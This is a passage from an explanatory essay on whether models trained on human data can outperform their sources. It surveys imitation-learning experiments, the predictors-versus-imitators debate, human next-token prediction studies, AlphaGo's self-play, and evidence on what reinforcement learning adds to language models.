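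In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters as areas of expertise and gave each source knowledge of either 1% or 10% of the facts. They also varied how strongly the sources kept to their own areas. With enough sources, the model came close to 100% accuracy at both levels of knowledge, and it did better the more the sources kept to their own areas.

It's less clear that the experiment shows selection overcoming shared misconceptions, because Abreu and colleagues don't state that the simulated sources made the same errors. If the errors were independent, as in the denoising experiment, some of the accuracy may have come from voting.

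Selection also shows how much transcendence depends on the choice of test. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. On a test that covers all three, it could easily beat each of a cryptographer, a lawyer and a literary scholar. On a test of cryptography alone, a model that only repeats the cryptographer can at best tie. This probably explains much of why chatbots seem to know more than any person, and they could seem that way even if specialists beat them in every field.

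### Facts that no single source holds

Generalization is the hardest of the three because no single source has the answer. Suppose one source identifies a film's writer and another lists the awards that writer won. Neither is enough to answer which awards the film's writer won, but a model that has learned from both might be able to. Abreu and colleagues call questions like this two-hop questions.

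They trained a larger model, with one billion parameters, on paragraphs from specialists who made no errors. To teach it the format, they added up to 80,000 two-hop facts that a single specialist could have worked out. They then tested it on questions that needed facts from two different specialists. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common entity of the right type. Writing the individual facts in more varied ways raised the figure to 37%, but rephrasing the two-hop facts made no difference.

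Letting the model name the intermediate entity before the final answer helped far more, raising accuracy above 60%. Each step then requires a fact that some source wrote down, so the problem becomes one of selection. Much of the difficulty was therefore in combining the facts without writing out the link between them.

Abreu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect some success. A model can store every two-hop fact separately, or it can store the individual facts and a general rule for combining them. If training favours simpler solutions, the model should learn the rule once the two-hop examples outnumber the individual facts by enough to offset the fixed amount of space needed to store the rule. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 individual facts, the model seems to have passed that point unless the rule takes up a lot of space, yet it got only about a third of the questions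 right. The argument may explain why more examples helped, but it doesn't predict well how much they help.

### Inferring a demonstrator's goal or skill

Well before these papers, researchers in robotics and game playing were trying to build systems that outperform their demonstrators. A model that infers what a demonstrator was trying to achieve might correct mistakes the demonstrator makes consistently, which a vote can't do.

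*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method for outperforming the demonstrator. It first trains a model to copy the demonstrator. Then it makes the copy act at random for a growing share of the time, which should make its play steadily worse. This produces a ranking from bad to better play without anyone scoring it. Finally, a second model learns a reward consistent with the ranking, and reinforcement learning trains a player to maximise that reward. If the reward captures what separates bad play from mediocre play, maximising it may produce good play.

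D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks (two simulated robots and seven Atari video games). Plain copying usually does about as well as the demonstrator's average, according to Brown and colleagues. They also prove that an imitator is guaranteed to beat that average if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible play by more than the imitator could lose through errors in the inferred reward and in training. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover learning from a nearly perfect demonstrator.

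Some of the results need careful interpretation. The demonstrators were partly trained programs, not people, and the reported scores are the best of three training runs. In the game Q*bert, D-REX scored about 22,500, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, but only by exploiting a known loophole. In Pong, it did much worse than the demonstrator.

Beliaev and colleagues, whose method estimates each demonstrator's skill, tested something close to selection. Their agent had to complete three small tasks in a row, such as unlocking a door and getting past lava, and it learned from three simulated demonstrators, each skilled at one task. As with the chess models, the agent's advantage over the best demonstrator disappeared as the demonstrators got better. When they acted almost entirely at random outside their own task, the agent scored 0.70 out of 1 and the best demonstrator 0.44. When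 they acted correctly 20% of the time outside their own task and otherwise at random, the scores were 0.86 and 0.76. At 50%, the best demonstrator was slightly ahead, and when all three were fully skilled at every task, the agent scored 0.89 and the best demonstrator 0.94.

On real chess endgames, the same method correctly ranked five groups of players by skill without seeing their ratings. The method assumes that unskilled people err at random, which is still in question. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) compares imitation methods partly on whether they can handle mistakes that follow a pattern.

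A recent method gets much larger gains, but imitation seems to contribute little to them. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for resembling the demonstrator with bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent beat the demonstrator, again a trained program, in all six Atari games tested, with an average score 5.33 times as high. Without the reward for resemblance, the agent still won in five games and averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from games where seeking novelty happens to earn points. On simulated robots, the improvement over earlier methods was smaller.

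### How much of this carries over to large language models?

These experiments show that a model trained by imitation can beat all of its sources, but not how often this happens with large language models. ChessFormer's training games had a rating cut-off, so we know the highest rating its best source could have had. Nobody has a score for each of the millions of people whose writing went into a chatbot, so we can't check directly whether the chatbot beats the best of them.

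Zhang and colleagues tested temperature on language. They gave pre-trained models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters questions about short Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This result fits the majority-vote explanation, but there were no human sources to compare the models with, so the experiment didn't test transcendence.

Lowering the temperature may also have little effect on a current chatbot. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that models' judgements about the meaning of sentences hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. Temperature makes little difference when a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer. Preference training may be part of the reason, because the typicality bias from the previous section raises the original probabilities to a power γ, which has the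 same effect as a temperature of 1/γ. If so, training has already favoured the original model's most probable answers before anyone chooses a temperature, and any shared misconceptions among them are harder to remove by sampling again.

The most important unknown is how independent the errors in real text are. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined both independent and correlated errors in a controlled setting. The training text contained 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would assign 50% of the probability to the correct solution and split the other 50% among all the possible errors.

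When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59% to 41%. Smaller models showed no such preference. When all the errors on a type of problem came from one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was no more than about 49%, whatever the size of the model, though it reached 56% against a false rule of a different design. So a real model can slightly favor correct solutions even without a low temperature, but mainly when the errors are hard to predict. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it when the errors were made predictable from the problem.

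Krestnikov also shows how easy it is to overstate the effect. Compared only with the single wrong solution in the training text, the correct solution gets the higher probability from the 86-million-parameter model 87% of the time. This is largely because the model spreads the rest of its probability over about a dozen possible errors, so each gets little. Low-temperature sampling would benefit from the same spread.

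Tests with real misconceptions are less encouraging. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models' ability to tell true claims from ones that merely sound true rose and fell during pre-training instead of improving steadily, so more human text doesn't reliably turn case B into case A.

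The closest thing to a test on everyday human judgements comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 published studies, using the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models agreed more with the students in studies where the students agreed more with one another.

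This pattern doesn't show whether the models have learned something like a majority view. Any group of coders will disagree more on ambiguous texts than on clear ones, so the two kinds of agreement would rise and fall together however the models arrived at their labels. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and instructions, and note that some texts may have no single correct label. The study is good evidence that models can match careful human coders on such tasks, but without correct labels it can't establish that they exceed them.

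Even where denoising works, it only recovers answers that some of the sources already gave. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. With generalization, a model can produce an answer that no source had, but in the experiments every fact the model combined came from someone's writing. Abreu and colleagues exclude what they call skill discovery, in which a model would learn to do something that none of its sources could do.

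## Is predicting human text limited to human ability?

The ways of outperforming sources described in the previous section all reuse things that somebody knew. But people also write down things they never had to work out, such as the reading on an instrument or the score of a football match. To predict text like that, a model may need abilities the writer didn't use.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) uses this point to argue against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. One commenter on the post recalls skilled Google engineers who held that view because they thought the internet is itself at human level.

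### Text that records more than its author could predict

Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Writing a line such as "8,633, 89, 97" only requires choosing two primes and multiplying them. But the product comes first, so anyone predicting the rest of the line has to factor it. With large enough primes, no known method can do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to manage it either. The example shows only that a line can be much harder to predict than to write.

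Predicting a text can require abilities its writer lacked, as with the results section of a scientific paper. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a historical example. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night. He never found the law behind its motion, but Johannes Kepler later worked it out from the same records. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more accurately it could predict Mars's position, including when Mars would appear to reverse direction.

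Some invented figures show how the training loss rewards this. Suppose Brahe gives Mars's position to the nearest arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) along its path, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the positions it can't rule out. The model's loss is then the natural logarithm of the number of those positions.

| What the model has learned | Positions left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mars is somewhere on a full circle | 21,600 | 9.98 |
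| Mars is within a certain degree, judging by recent entries | 60 | 4.09 |
| The orbit, so that only Brahe's measuring error is left | 4 | 1.39 |

Brahe needed none of this knowledge to write the entry because he could look at the sky. The model can't, so it can reach the lowest loss only by learning the orbit or something equally accurate.

This is compatible with the earlier result that a model matching its sources can't beat the best of them. That result limits the model to the accuracy of what the sources wrote, and Brahe wrote down good measurements. A model that matched his journal perfectly could predict Mars's position a month ahead about as accurately as Brahe could measure it on the night, though Brahe himself couldn't have predicted it that accurately.

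The argument is weaker for text that records people's own choices. The commenter titotal points out that a model trained on human chess games learns to predict what a champion like Magnus Carlsen would play, and the chess engine Stockfish would still beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replies that text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records named the winner first, a user could start a record with "White wins" and get stronger moves from the model. That should help, but the model would still be learning from moves that people chose.

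### Does a harder task produce a more capable model?

Yudkowsky adds that GPTs' task is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Two replies challenge this inference.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a human, but doubts that the difficulty of perfect prediction is very informative about a model that is nowhere near perfect. In Christiano's analogy, a model is trained to play rock paper scissors and is given its opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But if the model wins a third of the time, it is doing no better than chance, and the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant to its ability.

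Christiano also asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it. For example, you could ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people wrote down, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano thinks direct prediction can draw on tacit knowledge that no person has, but that copying human steps seems more useful for most economically relevant tasks.

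A model that copies steps from human text isn't necessarily limited to human level, since it may carry them out faster and with fewer mistakes, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes. But copying makes its reasoning depend more on what people have written, and the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a model will rely on copying or on another method.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote the most critical comment. Kulveit accepts that predicting internet text isn't capped at human intelligence, but rejects the claim that the task is harder than being human. Kulveit argues that the brain also tries to predict what its senses will receive next, and that doing so perfectly would require understanding everything observable in the universe. Physicists at a particle collider are working on a small part of that problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its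 Species* similarly compares how brains and language models learn.

Kulveit thinks the important differences between brains and models are the data they receive, how they are built, and how much computation they can use. With limited resources, a model could predict people by thinking much as they do, or in some very different way. This seems right, and it is consistent with the argument about Mars. The training loss rewards a model for learning the orbit, but the model may never learn it. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions studies in which models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

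### How well do people predict the next token?

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people and models directly in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using two online games. The players were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab, Redwood Research, and members of a Facebook group.

In the first game, a player saw part of a random web page, guessed the next token, saw the correct one and then guessed the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%.

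The team's earlier account, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gives GPT-3 a lower score of 49%. In that version, one player also beat the small model used for comparison, but made only 70 guesses. The gap between people and GPT-3 is large with either score.

Some of the gap comes from how models split text into tokens, which most people have never studied. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. However, this filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do, so it isn't clear how much of the change is due to unfamiliar tokens.

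Guessing one token also differs from models' training task, in which the loss depends on the probability given to the correct token. The second game therefore estimated people's perplexity, defined as 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂ of that probability. A perplexity of 20 means a predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Nobody can write out probabilities for about 50,000 tokens. Players instead saw two candidates, one from the original text and one generated by a model called GPT-2 small, and chose one of 11 percentages to show how likely each was to be the real one. Let h(y|c) be the probability that people give the correct token y after the text c, and let r(x, y|c) be how likely they think token x is relative to y. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1,

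h(y|c) = 1 / Σ_x r(x, y|c).

Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought the other two were half and a quarter as likely as the correct one. The ratios would sum to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the player's probability for the correct token would be 1/1.75, or 57%. With a full vocabulary, this would take far too many comparisons. The team used GPT-2 small to pick the alternatives, so players mostly compared plausible tokens. To correct for the uneven selection, the team divided each ratio by the chance that GPT-2 small would pick that token.

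A player who thought that GPT-2's tokens looked just like real ones would answer 50% whatever the text. The team therefore adjusted the scoring so that the best strategy was to report how likely the two tokens were in context and ignore where they came from.

Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons. The team measured humans and language models in the same way, and the estimated human perplexity was higher. In an earlier account, the team reported that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model.

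This result is harder to interpret than the first. It covers only 120 correct tokens, and the method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. The method also tends to underestimate perplexity, which makes people look better than they are. In tests on models, the error was at most half a bit, or a factor of about 1.4 in perplexity, but those tests used more comparisons per token than the human data did. But some players found the scoring confusing, and people may know which token is likelier without being able to tell 90% from 99%. Shlegeris and colleagues think poor calibration probably explains part of the high figure. Players didn't have to give probabilities in the first game, so it is better evidence that people are worse at the task.

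A commenter on the earlier account objects that neither game measures what the brain can do. The brain may predict language very well without being able to report its predictions in an unfamiliar game, and nobody has practiced guessing tokens for years the way professionals practice Go.

Reading speed avoids this objection, because people read predictable words faster without having to report anything. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies that compare reading times with the probabilities models assign to words. In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. This relationship reversed around 2022, and the better models now predict upcoming words more accurately than readers seem to.

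Oh and Linzen attribute language models' advantage over people in predicting text mainly to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Such a model can fill in Elvis Presley's birthplace, Tupelo, where many readers can't. It can also repeat a passage from many pages earlier almost perfectly. The evidence for this explanation is still mostly correlational. If the explanation is right, much of the models' advantage on ordinary text comes from knowing and remembering more, and not necessarily from better reasoning.

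### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting scientific results is a closer test of Yudkowsky's argument. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 recent abstracts and changed the findings in a copy of each, while keeping the text coherent. The task was to identify the original. The version with the lower perplexity counted as a model's choice, so the models didn't have to write an answer. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The 15 models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Experts who rated their knowledge of the topic most highly still scored 66.2%.

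The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods. The difficulty of a question for the models had a correlation of just 0.15 with its difficulty for humans, compared with 0.75 between two models. This looks like the tacit knowledge that Christiano describes. But choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting a result with no options to choose from, and an altered abstract might contain clues that it has been altered.

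In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. AI agents had up to eight hours, a computer and web search to rank the unseen outcomes of laboratory experiments. On the 100 public tasks, the best agent scored 0.478, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average for random rankings. The team had chosen most of those tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by trial scores of one of the models. This may have lowered the best agent's score. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, chosen without looking at model scores, 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than chance.

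These scores measure how far the agents are from perfect prediction, not how they compare with scientists. Some results may be impossible for either to predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts answered about 80% of questions correctly when they thought they could do so without an experiment, and about 5% when they thought they couldn't. The agents' rankings agreed more with one another than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), which suggests that the agents share some mistaken expectations.

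### Predicting a mediocre author well

A model can be superhuman at prediction and still produce work of ordinary human quality. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry when adding, and writes 47 + 38 = 75. A model that has seen the pupil's earlier work should predict 75. If it correctly predicts every answer in the pupil's exercise book, it will get the same marks for arithmetic as the pupil. Likewise, a model that accurately predicts what a mediocre essayist would write next will produce a mediocre essay.

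When a model correctly predicts a human mistake, the prediction alone doesn't show whether the model could have done better. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself. That is possible, but Kulveit points out that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the process that caused it. For example, if a person forgets to carry and gets 75 instead of 85, a model could predict 75 by also adding without carrying, and never compute 85.

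A model can also predict text better than people and still write worse. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherently than GPT-2, despite being worse at predicting tokens. A writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, even when they differ in wording that hardly affects the quality of the text. A commenter on their earlier account makes the same point about a robot that learns tennis by copying players. Most people would call the robot human-level once it played as well as a human, even if it could already predict an expert's next muscle movement better than any person.

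In the Mars example, a model that has narrowed the position down to 60 arcminutes is already a useful predictor. But if it writes the next journal entry at a temperature of 1, it picks one of those 60 positions at random and states it as precisely as Brahe would have. The figure is probably wrong, and the reader can't tell that the model gave 59 others the same probability.

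## What changes when models learn from results instead of human examples?

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for achieving a result, such as winning a game, giving a correct final answer or writing a program that passes its tests, rather than for matching what a person wrote. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the result, and if a method works, the model gets full reward even if no person has ever used it.

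### Learning Go from people and from self-play

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, began by learning from people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a neural network learned to predict players' next moves from 30 million positions on KGS, an online Go server. On positions it hadn't seen, it predicted the player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

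The team then copied this network and trained the copy on results. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. It beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network that had learned only by imitation won 11% of its games against Pachi.

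In matches, AlphaGo combined its networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. The imitation network supplied better candidate moves for this search than the reinforcement learning network did, even though it was the weaker player on its own. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

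*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. In each position, its neural network gives every move a probability and estimates who will win. A tree search then runs 1,600 simulations from that position and produces better move probabilities, which the program uses to choose its move. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate towards the actual winner. Each improved network makes the next search stronger.

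AlphaGo Zero trains its move predictions with cross-entropy, the same loss that language models use. So it still learns by imitation in a sense, but it imitates the output of its own search, which keeps improving, rather than human games, whose quality is fixed by the skill of the people who played them.

For comparison, the team trained a second network of identical design on human games from KGS. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. It also played better at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3% of professionals' moves. Unlike the models in the previous section, which predict people very well but perform no better than they do, AlphaGo Zero played far better than professionals but was mediocre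 at predicting their moves.

The team also rated its programs on a common scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player should win about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | yes, then self-play | 4,858 |
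| AlphaGo Zero | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master began by imitating people, then trained through the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero and became far stronger than any person. Starting from human data therefore didn't limit it to human-level play. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, but Master also used features that people had designed by hand, so the result can't be attributed to the human games alone. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching during play, as the last row shows.

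AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, a type of capture that beginners learn early.

Silver and colleagues say the method fits best in two-player games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. The program needs exact rules to simulate moves and to score the final position, and few other activities have exact rules for either.

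### The argument for an "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on both programs, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that human data alone is unlikely to yield superhuman ability in many fields. They expect a new generation of agents to reach it by learning mainly from their own experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they also think progress driven only by human data is slowing. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, which holds that the biggest advances come from large amounts of computation and very little built-in human knowledge.

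Go supports this argument about as well as any single example could, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

Models trained on human data alone have already outperformed people at some tasks. The chess model described earlier played about 500 points above its strongest sources, and language models beat neuroscientists at picking out real results. The "human data alone" claim is too strong if it means that imitation never exceeds people. It holds up better as a claim about discovery, because those models drew on what people had already played or recorded.

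A larger difficulty is finding a source of reward. In Go, a program can use the rules to score every finished game with very little computation, so AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days. For the patient with a stiff neck, it may take days to learn whether the advice was good, no developer can try millions of replies on real patients, and no simple program can score the outcome. In practice, developers go back to physicians' preferences and rubrics, which makes human judgement the target again. Results are also generally weaker on tasks that need judgement.

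In *Entry #3*, one of the harshest responses, Gerard Sans objects to the essay's basic assumptions and speculative vocabulary, and says it dismisses known technical problems. This is a reasonable complaint about the essay's confidence, but it gives little reason to think that learning from results would fail where a good reward exists.

Today's language models learn from both human data and experience, as AlphaGo Master did, so the choice between the two is less stark than the essay's title suggests.

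### How language models combine the two

A language model comes to reinforcement learning with probabilities it learned from human text, and often from demonstrations too. Call these π_ref(y|x), the starting probability of answer y to question x. A common form of the training has the same aim as the preference training described earlier, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref:

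E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

π stands for the new probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) equals Σ π log(π/π_ref). The larger β is, the more training keeps the model close to its starting point rather than maximizing reward.

The solution is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange to get r = β(log π\* − log π_ref + log Z). If you substitute this for r in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

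β log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*).

The model can't change the first part. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best solution.

Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. At β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is about 7.4, so the right answer's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.074 while the wrong answers keep their combined weight of 0.99. The right answer's new probability is 0.074/(0.074 + 0.99), or about 7%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the right answer's probability reaches 99.6%.

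| Starting probability of the right answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| one in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature drove the probability of the right answer in case B from 35% to zero. By contrast, training the same model with a reward of 1 for the right answer and β = 0.5 raises that probability to 80%. Popularity still matters at the start, but the reward can outweigh it. This depends on the reward being correct. If the stored answer were the misconception, training would reinforce that instead.

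In practice, reinforcement learning is limited because it can only reward answers the model actually produces. With eight attempts per question, an answer with a probability of 1% turns up about 8% of the time. An answer with a probability of one in a million turns up for about one question in 125,000, so training can rarely reward it. The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case, where the probability is exactly zero and multiplying it by any reward still gives zero. This is the basis for a common argument that reinforcement learning can't teach a model anything new, but real language models give every possible token at least a tiny probability.

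But the formula treats every question separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is about one in a million. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, that chance becomes 12%, even though the model may never have solved a problem like it during training. Much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning is about how often this kind of improvement happens.

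### Does the training add ability or only make it reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is correct. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it shows which problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows why both pass@1 and pass@256 are useful. Before training, a model solves one problem 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

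Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. They compared models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

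Lucky guesses could explain this, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also hard to credit for the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

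They conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't extend its ability beyond the original model's. The loss of coverage resembles that in AlphaGo, where the network trained to win suggested a narrower set of moves. Raising the trained models' temperature to make their output more varied recovered only part of the lost coverage.

In the same experiments, imitation did expand what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its original version at every value of k. That makes sense because DeepSeek-R1 could supply solutions that the smaller model would hardly ever produce. The result doesn't show how such solutions originally arise, since DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

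How much the pass@k results matter depends on what "ability" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The test is much more meaningful at k = 128, but most people ask a chatbot once and can't tell which of 128 answers is right. For them, a rise from 2% to 90% in the chance that a single answer is correct is, in practice, a new ability.

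To show that training adds more than reliability, researchers need problems that the original model fails even after a very large number of attempts. Liu and colleagues' ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) claimed to have found some. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains came on puzzles made of letters on a grid, where the original model had done poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* adds that much of the evidence for such gains comes from training on large, mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to tell which problems taught the model what. Its own experiments use families of artificial problems that require unfamiliar strategies. Training in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on one family.

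In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language so that they could check every step a model took. Its rules replace one string of letters with another. For example, "dff" can shrink to "b". They trained a small model on chains of single steps, then gave it long strings to reduce to one letter and rewarded it only for reaching the right letter in the right format.

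The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time, so it had to find shortcuts. For example, if "ae" shrinks to "c", and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" can shrink directly to "a". The original model had seen the single steps but no such shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, it solved 17.5% of them, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved the hardest problems within 16 attempts.

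For roughly the first 5,000 rounds of training, the model mostly got better at single steps. Only then did valid shortcuts become more common, and they overtook single steps after about 12,500 rounds. By the end, most of the shortcuts that combined successive steps were ones the model had already used earlier in training. A short training run would not have shown this shift, which may partly explain why studies disagree.

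The researchers also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This worked faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and copying the whole attempt reinforces those steps too. The reinforcement learning method also used the failed attempts, comparing them with successful attempts at the same problem. A habit that was more common in the failures became less likely, even if it also appeared in some successes.

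This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce strategies the original model would almost never use. It is weaker evidence of wholly new ability, because each shortcut combines steps that were in the training data, and the 256-token limit made the shortcuts necessary. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, learned to simplify logic circuits. In that study, the model also used the shortcuts on a type of problem that had never required them in training.

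*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) comes closer to Yue and colleagues' view. It examines 29 school-level problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another experiment, much of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in the expected format, although 2,000 more steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41% when format didn't count.

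These findings are compatible. On problems a model can already solve sometimes, short training mostly makes it succeed more often. With longer training on problems that build on one another, a model can combine known steps into procedures it would almost never have produced before. The models in these studies are small by the standards of leading AI companies, and it isn't clear whether the balance between these effects is the same in larger ones.

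### Proofs that no person had found

Between September and November 2026, AI systems proved three famous results that no person had managed to prove. These proofs are a more direct test of whether models can go beyond what people know. Each has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. The agents could run code, read a stored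 copy of the internet and message one another, and they had written about 130 billion tokens by the time they found the proof.

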